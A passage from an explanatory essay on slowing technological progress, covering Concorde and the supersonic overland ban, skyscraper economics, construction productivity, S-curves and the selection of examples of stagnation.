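Concorde flew 2.4 times as fast as the 747, but its lift-to-drag ratio was 2.4 times lower, so the two effects on range cancelled out. Its engines also burned twice as much fuel per hour for the same thrust, which halved its range. Drag still accounts for the whole penalty, because the engines pushed the aircraft 2.4 times as far in each hour and so needed about 17 per cent less fuel per kilometre than the 747's engines to produce the same thrust.

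The gap in fuel use per seat was larger, because more of Concorde's weight was fuel and structure. Concorde weighed up to 185 tonnes at take-off and had 100 seats, while a 747-400 weighed up to 397 tonnes and had around 400. Concorde burned about 13 kilograms of fuel per kilometre and the 747-400 about 12, so Concorde used more than four times as much per seat.

### The sonic boom and the 1973 ban

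The shock waves also reach the ground. A NASA engineer explained to FlightGlobal that they come off the nose, the tail and every major part in between. On the way down they usually merge into two, which people hear as a double bang. An aircraft makes this *sonic boom* for as long as it flies supersonically, not just when it passes Mach 1. From 50,000 feet, the boom covers a strip roughly 50 miles wide along the whole route. Concorde's boom raised the pressure on the ground by about 1.9 pounds per square foot. That is a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the rise was abrupt enough to startle people and rattle windows.

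In 1964, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how much sonic booms would bother people by having military jets make 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. The FAA banned supersonic civil flight over land in 1973, and other countries adopted similar rules. The ban limits speed rather than noise, so a quieter supersonic aircraft would not have given an airline any new routes over the United States.

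### Whether the ban was the obstacle

The order of events suggests that the ban on supersonic flight over land was not the only obstacle to supersonic airliners. Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned supersonic airliner in March 1971, two years before the ban. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, also before the ban took effect. However, the FAA had proposed the rule in 1970, so Congress and the airlines could anticipate it.

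The ocean routes are a better test, because the ban never applied to them. Concorde could legally have flown from Los Angeles to Tokyo, but its range was about 7,200 kilometres and the trip is about 8,800. In the 1990s, NASA and Boeing studied a 300-passenger airliner that would cross the Pacific at Mach 2.4 and slow down over land. NASA spent over a billion dollars on the research and ended it in 1999, after Boeing decided it could not build such an aircraft profitably in the foreseeable future. The research had not yet solved the physical problems at a price airlines would pay.

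The Soviet Union let its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, fly over land, but the aircraft made only 55 passenger flights, all between Moscow and Alma-Ata in 1977 and 1978. This is weaker evidence about demand, since the aircraft was unreliable and an airline without competitors had little reason to care about speed.

The policy analysts Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond have argued for ending the ban. The best argument on their side is that more sales would have spread the development cost over more aircraft. Development cost at least £107 million for each of the 14 Concordes in airline service, several times the price of about £23 million that the makers were asking in 1977. With 200 aircraft, it would have cost £7.5–10.5 million each. Routes across the United States might have created enough demand for a production run of that size, and for improved versions later. So the ban probably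 made a weak business case much worse, though it does not explain Concorde's short range.

The law has not blocked research in the same way. FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft* (2019) notes that companies could already request permission for test flights over land under criteria from the 1970s. But companies had little reason to pay for such tests while airlines could not use the results.

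### What the new rules would allow

The ban may soon end. An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to repeal it by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed that deadline but published a proposal on 2 July 2026. The proposal would let civil aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the boom raises the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). Concorde's boom raised it by about 18 times as much.

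The limit would also cover booms that bounce off the ground or bend back down from the upper atmosphere. Operators would have to show that they comply, by measurement, modelling or other methods, according to Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026). Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the FAA planned a second proposal, on take-off and landing noise, for later in 2026 and wanted to finalize both by mid-2027. In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight that produces no boom at the surface. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in the Senate in July.

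Airlines could meet the limit by flying only slightly faster than sound, a technique called *Mach cutoff*. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends into the warmer air near the ground. If the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back up before it reaches the ground.

This limits aircraft to much lower speeds than Concorde's. The speed of sound is about 1,062 km/h at cruising height and about 1,225 km/h at the ground on a mild day, so the highest speed without wind is about Mach 1.15. Over the 3,980 kilometres from New York to Los Angeles, cruising at that speed instead of Mach 0.85 would save about 70 minutes, cutting the time from about 4 hours 24 minutes to 3 hours 15 minutes, not counting climb and landing.

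The start-up Boom Supersonic has shown that the technique works on a small aircraft. Its one-seat demonstrator, the XB-1, first exceeded Mach 1 in January 2025. Free Times reports that a second supersonic flight in February kept the pressure change on the ground below the limit that the FAA later proposed. The company wants Overture, its planned airliner for 60 to 80 passengers, to use Mach cutoff over land and fly at Mach 1.7 over water. United, American and Japan Airlines have placed orders or taken options. But no Overture has flown, and the company has to develop the engine itself because Rolls-Royce withdrew from the project in 2022. The XB-1 did not test the engine, range or operating costs that will decide whether airlines can fly Overture profitably.

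### NASA's quieter boom

NASA's X-59 could allow higher speeds over land if it works as intended. Lockheed Martin gave it a very long nose and placed the engine on top to keep the shock waves from merging, so that the pressure on the ground rises gradually. The intended sound has been compared to a car door slamming 20 feet away (AIAA, *NASA’s X-59 Moves Closer to Boom-Free Supersonic Travel*, 2026).

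The X-59 first flew in October 2025. It reached about Mach 1.1 on 5 June 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Reaches Supersonic Speed*). A week later, it reached its planned cruising conditions of Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet. Its handling closely matched the simulations over its first 25 flights, according to dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight*.

None of these flights shows how loud the X-59 is. GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026) explains that an F-15 flew alongside to monitor the aircraft, and its boom drowned out the sound NASA wants to study. NASA took ownership of the X-59 on 18 November 2026 and still has to do the acoustic tests. An F-15 with a probe will measure the shock waves close to the X-59, and instruments on the ground will record what remains of them after they pass through the atmosphere. NASA then plans to fly over several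 American communities, ask residents what they heard, and give the results to regulators.

Even a quiet X-59 might not satisfy the FAA's proposal. The proposal would limit the pressure change to 0.11 pounds per square foot, but loudness also depends on how suddenly the pressure rises, so a boom with a gradual rise could sound soft and still exceed the limit. If the X-59's boom does, regulators would need a standard based on loudness before airlines could benefit from the design.

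### What passengers will pay to save time

Concorde's fares give a rough idea of the demand. Flying Concorde saved about seven and a half hours on a return trip between London and New York. Compared with the cheapest fare in 1997, passengers paid about $1,000 extra for each hour saved, and few people value their time that highly. But Concorde tickets typically cost only about a fifth more than first-class ones. If that was also true in 1997, passengers who would otherwise have flown first class paid about $1,300 extra, or roughly $180 for each hour saved.

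There were enough such people to fill a few flights a day. British Airways made an operating profit on Concorde for much of the 1980s and 1990s. It had raised fares after learning that many customers, whose companies paid for the tickets, thought they were more expensive than they were. But the airline never had to recover the development costs, and by the mid-1990s New York was almost the only year-round destination left.

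Fuel was a small part of Concorde's fare. At about $200 a tonne in 1997, the fuel for one seat on one crossing cost around $150. Drag hurt Concorde's economics mainly by limiting its seating and range. Each aircraft's fixed costs were spread over only 100 passengers, and specialist maintenance was expensive for such a small fleet.

Ordinary long-haul flights also became more comfortable for the same wealthy customers. British Airways introduced fully flat beds in first class in the mid-1990s and in business class in 2000. A passenger who sleeps on an overnight flight from New York to London loses few waking hours, so a faster flight saves less useful time.

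Boom Supersonic expects airlines to charge fares similar to those for business class. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, estimated in 2018 that a new supersonic airliner would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as a subsonic one. In the best case, it would burn about three times as much as subsonic business class, where each seat takes up much more of the cabin. These estimates are for a modelled aircraft, and Boom's Overture might do better. But they suggest that passengers will still have to pay a substantial premium, which on flights across the United States would save them only about an hour.

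Physics, law and demand all limited supersonic flight. Physics made it expensive, the high cost left few customers, and the ban removed some of the routes those customers might have flown. More research could reduce the drag or soften the boom, but a supersonic airliner might still be too expensive to sell in large numbers. Ordinary airliners stay near Mach 0.85 because that is close to the commercial optimum, even though the technical limit is well above Mach 2.

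### What aircraft research achieved instead

Manufacturers put most of their research into other improvements, which continued. The ICCT found that the average fuel burn of new airliners, adjusted for payload and distance, fell by 41 per cent between 1970 and 2019.

Much of this came from engines that move more air at a lower speed. If an engine's exhaust leaves at a speed Vj and the aircraft flies at V, the share of the exhaust's added energy that actually pushes the aircraft forward is

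efficiency = 2/(1 + Vj/V)

A jet engine's propulsive efficiency is 67 per cent when its exhaust moves twice as fast as the aircraft, and 87 per cent when it moves 1.3 times as fast. Early jet engines sent all their air through the hot core and expelled it very fast. The engines on a Boeing 787 send about nine times as much air around the core as through it, which lowers the average exhaust speed. This requires a very wide fan, which would cause too much drag on a supersonic aircraft. The most successful line of engine research therefore reduced the cost of subsonic flight but did not make supersonic flight easier.

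Flying also became much safer. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Research explains only part of the improvement, because better training and stricter oversight contributed alongside more reliable engines and instruments that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft.

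Longer range has saved some passengers time. Since 2018, Qantas has flown nonstop between Perth and London, a distance of 14,500 kilometres that no airliner in the 1960s could cover with a full load of passengers. Skipping a two-hour stop saves more time than flying at Mach cutoff would between New York and Los Angeles.

Adjusted for inflation, the average fare per passenger-kilometre on US domestic flights fell by roughly half between 1978 and 2019, partly because fuel costs per seat fell. The United States also stopped regulating fares in 1978, which increased competition, and airlines learned to fill more of their seats. Airlines worldwide filled little more than half of their seats around 1970 and over 80 per cent in 2019.

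Research productivity may have fallen despite these gains. Fuel burn fell by 41 per cent over 49 years, which is only about 1 per cent a year, and if manufacturers spent more and more on research to achieve that, their returns diminished. But judging all aviation research by cruising speed would put its productivity at about zero, even though most of that research had other aims.

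## Tall buildings: the technical limit and the height that pays

The world's tallest building is now more than twice as tall as the record holder in 1958, while airliners fly no faster than they did then. Even so, people cite tall buildings as an example of slowing progress, partly because the Empire State Building held the record for about 40 years. The table gives official heights, which include spires but not antennas.

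| Building | Completed | Height | Average yearly growth since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire State Building, New York | 1931 | 381 m | – |
| World Trade Center, New York | 1972 | 417 m | 0.2% |
| Sears (now Willis) Tower, Chicago | 1974 | 442 m | 3.0% |
| Petronas Towers, Kuala Lumpur | 1998 | 452 m | 0.1% |
| Taipei 101 | 2004 | 508 m | 2.0% |
| Burj Khalifa, Dubai | 2010 | 828 m | 8.5% |

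The record height almost doubled between 1997 and 2010, after rising by only 61 metres in the previous 66 years, so the earlier slowdown did not mean that buildings had reached their limit. The record rose in large jumps separated by long pauses, rather than along the straight line that Baird saw, so the trend depends heavily on the years one picks. The record grew by 2.6 per cent a year between the Woolworth Building (241 metres, 1913) and the Empire State Building, then by 0.3 per cent a year until 1974 and by 1.8 per cent a year from 1974 to 2010.

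Tracking the tallest building completed each year, whether or not it set a record, gives more data points than tracking records alone. Ahlfeldt and Barr (2021), in *The Economics of Skyscrapers*, find that the height of these buildings grew by an average of 1.3 per cent a year over 120 years. They link jumps in height to periods when new construction methods coincided with economic growth.

The official heights overstate the recent gains, because much of the extra height is above the highest occupied floor. That floor is at about 413 metres in the Sears Tower, 375 in the Petronas Towers and 585 in the Burj Khalifa. By this measure, the Petronas Towers never held the record, and the rise from the Sears Tower to the Burj Khalifa was 42 per cent instead of 87. In 2013, the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat, which certifies the records, calculated that 44 of the 72 buildings over 300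 metres would be shorter than that without the part above their highest occupied floor.

The next record holder will probably be Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, which should reach at least 1,000 metres. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal announced it in 2011 and promised to build it in 36 months. Work stopped in 2018 at 63 floors and resumed in January 2025 (Gulf News, *Jeddah Tower crosses 116 floors, aims for completion by end-2028*, 2026). By late October 2026 the tower had 121 floors and was 484 metres tall (Kim, *Future world’s tallest building about to hit major construction milestone*, 2026). On 1 December it was still below 500 metres (TradeArabia, *Jeddah Tower on track for two major milestones*, 2026).

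One of the architects told Kim that the tower was "nominally" on track for August 2028, but a month earlier the developer's chief executive had moved completion to late 2028 because of rising costs. If the tower reaches 1,000 metres that year, the height record will have grown by about 1.1 per cent a year since 2010, close to its average since 1931. The observation deck will be at 630 metres, according to Zawya's *Jeddah Tower expected to rise to at least 167 stories*, so more than a third of the tower will be above it.

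### Why height gets more expensive

The lower floors of a building carry the weight of all the floors above, so a taller building needs thicker columns. It also has to withstand more force from the wind. If wind were equally strong at every level, a tower twice as tall and just as wide would catch twice the force at twice the average height. The bending force at its base would be four times as large, and with the same stiffness its top would sway 16 times as far. Real wind is stronger higher up, which makes both increases larger.

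Wind also forms vortices that break away from alternate sides of a tower and push it from side to side. If they break away at the same rate as the tower naturally sways, the swaying grows, which can make people on the upper floors feel sick and puts a heavy load on the structure (Centrum.cz's *Jeddah Tower roste ke kilometru výšky* (2026)).

Engineers have found several ways to resist wind with less material. In the 1960s, Fazlur Khan developed the *framed tube*, which has closely spaced columns in the outer walls, joined by stiff beams, so the whole building resists wind like a hollow tube. This works because material far from the centre resists bending much better than material near it. The Sears Tower, a bundle of nine tubes, contains about 161 kilograms of steel per square metre of floor, compared with about 206 in the Empire State Building, which is 61 metres shorter.

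The Burj Khalifa has a *buttressed core*, a six-sided concrete core with three wings that brace each other. The wings step back at different heights, so the tower's width varies and the vortices don't all form at a single frequency. The architects compared different shapes for the 632-metre Shanghai Tower in a wind tunnel. According to Centrum.cz, twisting the façade by 120 degrees and narrowing it by 55 per cent towards the top cut the wind load by up to 24 per cent compared with a plain box.

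Lifts cause a different problem, because those that serve the upper floors take up space on every floor below. Suppose that each group of ten floors needs its own lifts, and that their shafts fill 3 per cent of every floor they pass through. The shafts then take 9 per cent of all floor space in a 50-floor building. In a 100-floor building they take 16.5 per cent overall and 30 per cent on the lowest floors. Builders can save much of this space with *sky lobbies*, where passengers change from express to local lifts. Several local lifts can then run one above another in the same shaft. Builders can also use double-deck lifts, which stack two cabins in one shaft. Jeddah Tower will have 59 lifts, five of them double-deck, according to Khaleej Times' *Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Tower rises past half of Burj Khalifa’s height* (2026).

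Lift ropes also have to carry their own weight, as in Baird's example, which in practice limits a single lift with steel ropes to about 500 metres of travel. In 2013, the Finnish company Kone introduced a much lighter carbon-fibre rope for journeys of up to 1,000 metres, and Jeddah Tower's original lift contract included it. Even with steel ropes, passengers could go higher than 500 metres by changing lifts.

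Evacuation takes longer too. At 20 to 30 seconds a floor, walking down 150 floors takes 50 to 75 minutes, even without queues. Very tall buildings therefore need protected refuge floors, and some use protected lifts for evacuation. Both take up space that the owner could otherwise rent out.

Construction time adds to the cost because the developer pays interest for years before any tenant moves in. If spending is spread evenly over the construction period and the interest rate is 8 per cent, taking five years instead of two adds about 12 per cent to the cost. The builders of Jeddah Tower have recently added about four floors a month, and at that rate the structure of a 157-floor tower would take more than three years. Better equipment also saves time. The project's engineers originally expected to pump concrete up in stages, but Zawya reports that a single system can now pump it the full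 kilometre.

### The commercial optimum

Developers maximize profit by adding floors until the next one costs as much as it will earn. Ahlfeldt and Barr estimate both the costs and the earnings. Using construction costs from around the world, they find that the elasticity of cost per square metre with respect to the number of floors is about 0.1 for buildings of up to nine floors. For taller buildings it is 0.26 for offices and 0.56 for housing. Doubling the height thus makes each square metre about 20 per cent more expensive in a tall office building and 47 per cent more expensive in a residential tower. Homes need more plumbing, and they need more rooms with windows, which keeps each floor small.

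Rents rise much more slowly with height than costs do. In New York, the elasticity of office rent with respect to floor number is about 0.03, so an office on the 80th floor rents for only 2 per cent more than one on the 40th. For apartments the elasticity is about 0.07, which makes the difference 5 per cent. Another team found larger premiums for offices, with elasticities of 0.086 and 0.189 in two samples of US buildings, but even these are below the estimated elasticity of cost.

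The most profitable number of floors, S\*, is

S\* = (a / (c(1 + θ)))^(1/(θ − ω))

Here a is the value of all future rent from the ground floor, and c is the cost of a one-storey building. θ (theta) is the elasticity of cost, and ω (omega) is the elasticity of rent. The formula comes from setting the value of the next floor, a × S^ω, equal to its cost, c(1 + θ) × S^θ. This cost includes the stronger columns and extra lifts that the new floor requires below it.

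Suppose a one-storey building costs $1 million and the rent from its floor is worth $9.4 million. θ = 0.5 and ω = 0.03 are those Ahlfeldt and Barr use for offices in their model of a city.

| Floor | Cost of adding it | Value of its rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | $4.7 million | $10.1 million |
| 25th | $7.5 million | $10.4 million |
| 50th | $10.6 million | $10.6 million |
| 75th | $13.0 million | $10.7 million |
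| 100th | $15.0 million | $10.8 million |

The developer earns the most from a 50-floor tower, about $160 million before paying for the land. A 100-floor tower would earn about $48 million, or $112 million less. If developers compete for the site, its price will approach the $160 million that a 50-floor tower can earn, so the taller tower would lose money. In this example, an engineer could still design a tower of 100 or 150 floors.

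Small changes in costs or rents can greatly change the optimal height. If rents rise by 10 per cent, it rises from 50 to 61 floors. If better engineering lowers θ from 0.5 to 0.45, it rises to 86. The formula exaggerates these effects for very tall towers, because it treats θ as constant and the real elasticity rises with height. But it shows how research could have a large effect on heights without producing a new record, by making ordinary towers cheaper.

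Some evidence suggests that this happened. In *Tall Buildings and Land Values*, Ahlfeldt and McMillen (2018) found that building heights in Chicago became much more responsive to land prices between 1870 and 2010, which would make sense if adding floors had become cheaper. From similar data for Chicago and New York, Ahlfeldt and Barr tentatively estimate that the cost of height fell by about 2 per cent a year over the twentieth century. The estimate is indirect, since historical construction costs are hard to find, and it assumes that developers' ability to substitute building for land did not change.

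### Prestige and profit

Some developers may build higher than is most profitable to win the record or to discourage a rival from competing for it. If this were common, a city's tallest building would often be much taller than its second tallest. Ahlfeldt and Barr find that the two heights are usually closely related, though Dubai is an exception. The Burj Khalifa might still have made commercial sense, because its developer also owned much of the surrounding land, which the tower made more valuable.

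Even the Empire State Building, famous for its empty offices in the 1930s, was a reasonable investment. Ahlfeldt and Barr reconstructed its finances up to 2009 and found that it returned 5.4 per cent a year above the risk-free interest rate, compared with 4.3 per cent for the stock market. Its long time as the world's tallest building is therefore not evidence that it was far too tall for its time, especially since the Depression and the Second World War ended the demand for anything taller.

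Khaleej Times attributes Jeddah Tower's delays to economic and political problems and the pandemic, and no known engineering limit caused its seven-year halt. The technical limit is evidently above the Burj Khalifa's 828 metres and, if Jeddah Tower's designers are right, above 1,000. In Ahlfeldt and Barr's model of a city without height limits, the tallest building that makes commercial sense has just under 70 floors.

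### Height limits

In many places, the law keeps buildings well below the most profitable height. New York's 1916 zoning law required the upper floors of tall buildings to be set back from the street, and Washington has restricted building heights since before the First World War. When Ahlfeldt and Barr were writing, neither Ireland nor Portugal had a building of 150 metres or more.

Planners limit heights because tall buildings cast shadows and bring traffic, but the limits can be costly. In the same model, capping all buildings at ten floors lowers total land rents by the equivalent of 5.8 per cent of the city's economic output. For a city like Houston, which has no formal zoning, that would be about $23 billion a year. This estimate leaves out the cap's benefits, which are more sunlight and less congestion.

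Such laws explain why many cities have few towers, but not why the world height record stopped rising for a time. A developer who wanted the record could build in a city that allowed it, as the record's moves from New York to Chicago, Kuala Lumpur, Taipei and Dubai suggest. Supersonic flight was different, because a ban over one large country removed some of the most valuable routes.

### How much research construction does

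Tall buildings would support the sceptical argument only if a lot of research had produced little extra height. But the construction industry does relatively little research. The consultancy McKinsey estimated in 2016 that it spent less than 1 per cent of its revenue on R&D, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 per cent for cars and aerospace.

The US national accounts show a similar pattern. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2022) reports that intellectual property, which includes R&D and software, made up 4.0 per cent of the sector's capital in 2020, compared with 7.4 per cent in the whole economy. The accounts recorded none for construction before 1970.

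These figures leave out much of the research that made towers taller. Lift makers count as manufacturing, and structural engineering firms as professional services. The framed tube also depended on mainframe computers, which other industries had developed for other purposes. So construction companies' R&D can't measure the research effort behind building heights, and nobody seems to have compiled a better measure.

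The productivity problem in construction concerns workers rather than researchers. Goolsbee and Syverson report that value added per worker in US construction was about 40 per cent lower in 2020 than in 1970. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, finds that construction output per worker was about the same in 2023 as in 1948, while output per worker in the economy as a whole more than tripled.

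The main objection is that these figures depend on how statisticians adjust for prices. From 1970, the official price index for construction rose by 5.5 per cent a year, compared with 3.4 per cent for the whole economy. When Goolsbee and Syverson use the general index instead, construction productivity grows almost as fast as productivity elsewhere. If buildings had improved in ways not measured by the construction index, such as better insulation or fire safety, the index would overstate inflation, because part of the rise in prices would be payment for higher quality.

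To avoid the problem, they count houses. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 homes per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Homes also became larger, so floor area per employee rose, but only by about 0.5 per cent a year, a quarter of the growth rate of output per worker across the economy.

Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Can Measurement Error Explain Slow Productivity Growth in Construction?*, estimated the value of unrecorded quality improvements in several ways and added the other likely faults in the price indexes. Together, these errors could have lowered measured productivity growth by at most three quarters of a percentage point a year. Correcting for them would raise average growth between 1987 and 2019 from −0.5 to about 0.2 per cent a year, still well below any other major industry.

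A study of individual tasks found more improvement. Goodrum, Haas and Glover, whose work Garcia and Molloy cite, compared the hours needed for 200 construction activities in 1976 and 1998 and found an average productivity gain of 31 per cent. Workers could have become faster at many tasks while whole projects became slower, for example because permits took longer. A revised version of Garcia and Molloy's paper, *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, supports this explanation, finding that productivity in building single-family homes fell most where housing supply was tightly constrained, especially where permits took a long time.

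A lack of research doesn't explain the timing of the stagnation well. Construction productivity grew faster than in the rest of the economy in the 1950s and much of the 1960s, when the accounts recorded no intellectual property for the sector. Companies began to invest in intellectual property only after the decline had started, and the decline continued anyway. These data cover the whole sector or ordinary houses, so they are weak evidence about towers. Engineers who worked on the problems of height found ways to use less steel, weaken the wind's effect and run lifts further. Without a measure of the effort this took, we can't tell whether each further gain in height needs more research than the last.

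## Whether new fields make up for old ones, and how the examples are chosen

People cite antibiotics, game graphics, supersonic flight and tall buildings because those fields already seemed to have slowed. A list like this can show that slowdowns happen, but not how common they are. It also leaves out new fields, which might progress fast enough to make up for the old ones.

### One S-curve or many

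*Toward a new AI winter?* and other models of innovation describe an S-curve with the logistic equation:

dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/u)

Here y is the technology's performance, u is its ceiling, and r is its growth rate when it is far below the ceiling. If r is 20 per cent a year, the technology improves by 18 per cent a year at a tenth of its ceiling, 10 per cent at half, and 2 per cent at nine tenths.

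The equation for an S-curve contains time but not research effort, so a flattening curve doesn't prove that returns to research are diminishing. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, gives the example of electricity in *Teasing apart the S-curves* (2020). Its use grew rapidly from the 1880s, then levelled off because power lines had reached nearly everyone in the country. That levelling off is weak evidence of how hard it was to build a better power station.

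Progress can also continue when every technology eventually stalls. Suppose each technology improves tenfold over 20 years and then stops, and a successor is always ready to take over. The best available performance then grows by about 12 per cent a year indefinitely, even though research on each technology eventually stops producing improvements. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made this distinction between individual technologies and overall progress, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), but he also claimed that each new curve is steeper than the last. The S-curve of one technology doesn't imply that the next will be steeper, or even that it will arrive on time.

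Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, doubt that technologies flatten in the long run. They track the best performance of any product in a field and argue that it grows exponentially, with random ups and downs. Part of the disagreement is about how to define a technology. If "DNA sequencing" means one chemical method, progress flattened, but if it means any way of reading DNA, a new method restarted progress.

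### How a list of slowdowns can mislead

Some fields will seem to slow down by chance. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and found that the faster a cost falls, the more its yearly change varies. For a technology that gets 10 per cent cheaper a year on average, the standard deviation of the yearly change is about 10 percentage points. The average change over ten years then has a standard deviation of about 3 points (10/√10). Someone who searched 200 such technologies for slowdowns would therefore find about five, or one in 40, that improved by an average of less than 4 per cent a year over a decade, even if their underlying rates stayed at 10 per cent.

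The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of field. Airliners stopped getting faster but kept getting cheaper to fly, and graphics chips kept improving after players stopped noticing. Computer processors can be an example of either continued progress or a slowdown. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) reports that clock frequency and the speed of running a single sequence of instructions have stopped rising or now rise much more slowly.

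### Fields chosen by a rule

The broadest sample comes from Singh and his co-authors, who sorted US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 fields. These fields contain 97 per cent of the patents, so nobody could leave out a field for improving too quickly or too slowly. They estimate that performance improved by 19 per cent a year in the average field. More than 60 per cent of fields improved by less than 12.5 per cent a year, but only 134 fields improved by less than 5 per cent.

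| Field | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Managing computer networks (the fastest) | 229% |
| Semiconductor devices | 43% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7% |
| Mechanical hair removal and skin treatment (the slowest) | 2% |

However, they had measured performance for only 30 technologies. They estimated the other rates from how central each field's patents are in the citation network. This centrality has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rates. The estimates for software and medicine are especially uncertain because researchers have rarely measured long-run performance in those fields.

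The method also assigns each field a single constant rate for the whole period, so it can't detect a slowdown. It can show that most technology hasn't stopped improving. But it doesn't measure research effort, so it can't show whether a field that improves by 14 per cent a year needs ten times as many researchers as before to keep up that rate.

Farmer and Lafond used measured costs, but they chose their technologies mainly by whether data were available. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear power. Dropping them makes sense in a study of how well one can forecast improving technologies, but it biases the sample towards progress. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose two- or threefold over the period they examined, and the price of coal has had no long-term trend for 150 years.

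### Five fields that improved quickly

DNA sequencing, solar panels, batteries, rocket launches and some recent medicines show how fast a physical technology can improve. But these are all successes, so the list is as selective as a list of slowdowns.

| Field | Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | cost of one human genome | over $95 million (2001) | $525 (2022) |
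| Solar panels | price per watt, in 2013 dollars | $1,910 (1956) | $0.82 (2013) |
| Lithium-ion batteries | price per kilowatt-hour | about $800 (2013) | about $108 (2025) |
| Rocket launch | cost per kilogram to low orbit | $54,500 (Space Shuttle) | $2,720 (Falcon 9, 2018) |
| Obesity drugs | average weight loss in the main trial | 8% (liraglutide, approved 2014) | 21% (tirzepatide, approved 2023) |

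The sequencing figures come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, via DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. The cost halved about every 14 months on average, faster than Moore's law. Much of the fall came after about 2008, when machines that read many DNA fragments at once replaced the older Sanger method. The decline has since slowed. Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022 and now claims $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026), a fall of about 12 per cent a year. Prices also depend on what they include, and Illumina (2026) lists $395 for a more complete genome with analysis.

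Cheaper sequencing also matters less to patients than it used to. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) reports that interpretation and genetic counselling often cost several thousand dollars. If they cost $3,000, cutting the price of sequencing from $600 to $60 lowers the total bill by only 15 per cent.

Solar panels kept getting cheaper after 2013, and by 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling them for around $0.10 a watt, often at a loss. But the panels are now a small part of the cost of a solar installation, and Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs have not fallen as quickly. Ordinary silicon panels are also approaching a physical limit on their efficiency. Good ones convert about 23 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and a single layer of silicon can't convert much more than 29 per cent.

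The battery prices come from annual surveys by the research company BloombergNEF. They fell by about 15 per cent a year from 2013 to 2025, but by only 8 per cent in 2025, and they rose in 2022 when lithium became expensive.

The fall in launch costs depends heavily on the starting point. The figures in the table are from the NASA engineer Harry Jones, who also estimated an average of $18,500 per kilogram for 1970–2000. The table's twentyfold fall is measured from the Space Shuttle, which was unusually expensive, and the fall from Jones's average is about sevenfold. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch rose from $62 million in 2018 to about $70 million in 2024. Reusing rockets had reduced SpaceX's own costs, but the company had few competitors that could force it to pass on the savings.

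Progress in obesity drugs has not clearly levelled off. In 2025, Eli Lilly reported an average weight loss of almost 29 per cent for its newer drug retatrutide. Treatment for hepatitis C also improved quickly, but has little room for further gains. Before 2011, the standard drugs cured roughly half of patients, and since 2014 newer ones have cured over 95 per cent.

### Whether new fields have made up the difference

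New fields have not fully made up for old ones. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, or growth per researcher, fell 41-fold in the US economy between the 1930s and the 2000s. Because this figure covers the whole economy, it doesn't depend on which examples are chosen, and it already includes the researchers who moved into new fields and the growth they produced.

This is compatible with rapid progress in a few fields because a field's effect on the economy depends on its size. Suppose 3 per cent of spending goes to a field that improves by 20 per cent a year, and the rest to fields that improve by 0.5 per cent. The small field adds 0.6 percentage points to overall growth and the others add 0.5, for a total of 1.1 per cent. If the small field's products get cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to compensate, its share of spending shrinks and so does its contribution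 to growth.

This is a strong argument against the claim that new fields fully make up for old ones, but it doesn't show how much new fields helped. Without them, research productivity might have fallen much further. The economy-wide figure also misses some benefits of free services, and part of the decline may come from markets that are slow to adopt good ideas, as Asterisk argues. Nobody has measured whether new fields are themselves becoming harder to find.

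### The stagnation thesis

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that America had used up its easiest sources of growth, though he expected growth to recover eventually. Robert Gordon is more pessimistic. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of 1870–1970, such as electricity, plumbing and cars, transformed daily life in ways that "could only happen once". The investor Peter Thiel argues that progress has continued in computing ("bits") but stagnated in the physical world ("atoms"), partly because of culture and regulation.

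The writer Freddie deBoer restates the case in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026). He thinks that someone transported from 1926 to 1976 would barely recognize the world, while someone taken from 1976 to 2026 would soon find it familiar. His main statistic is infant mortality. In the United States, about 100 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in 1900, 20 in 1970, and just under 6 now.

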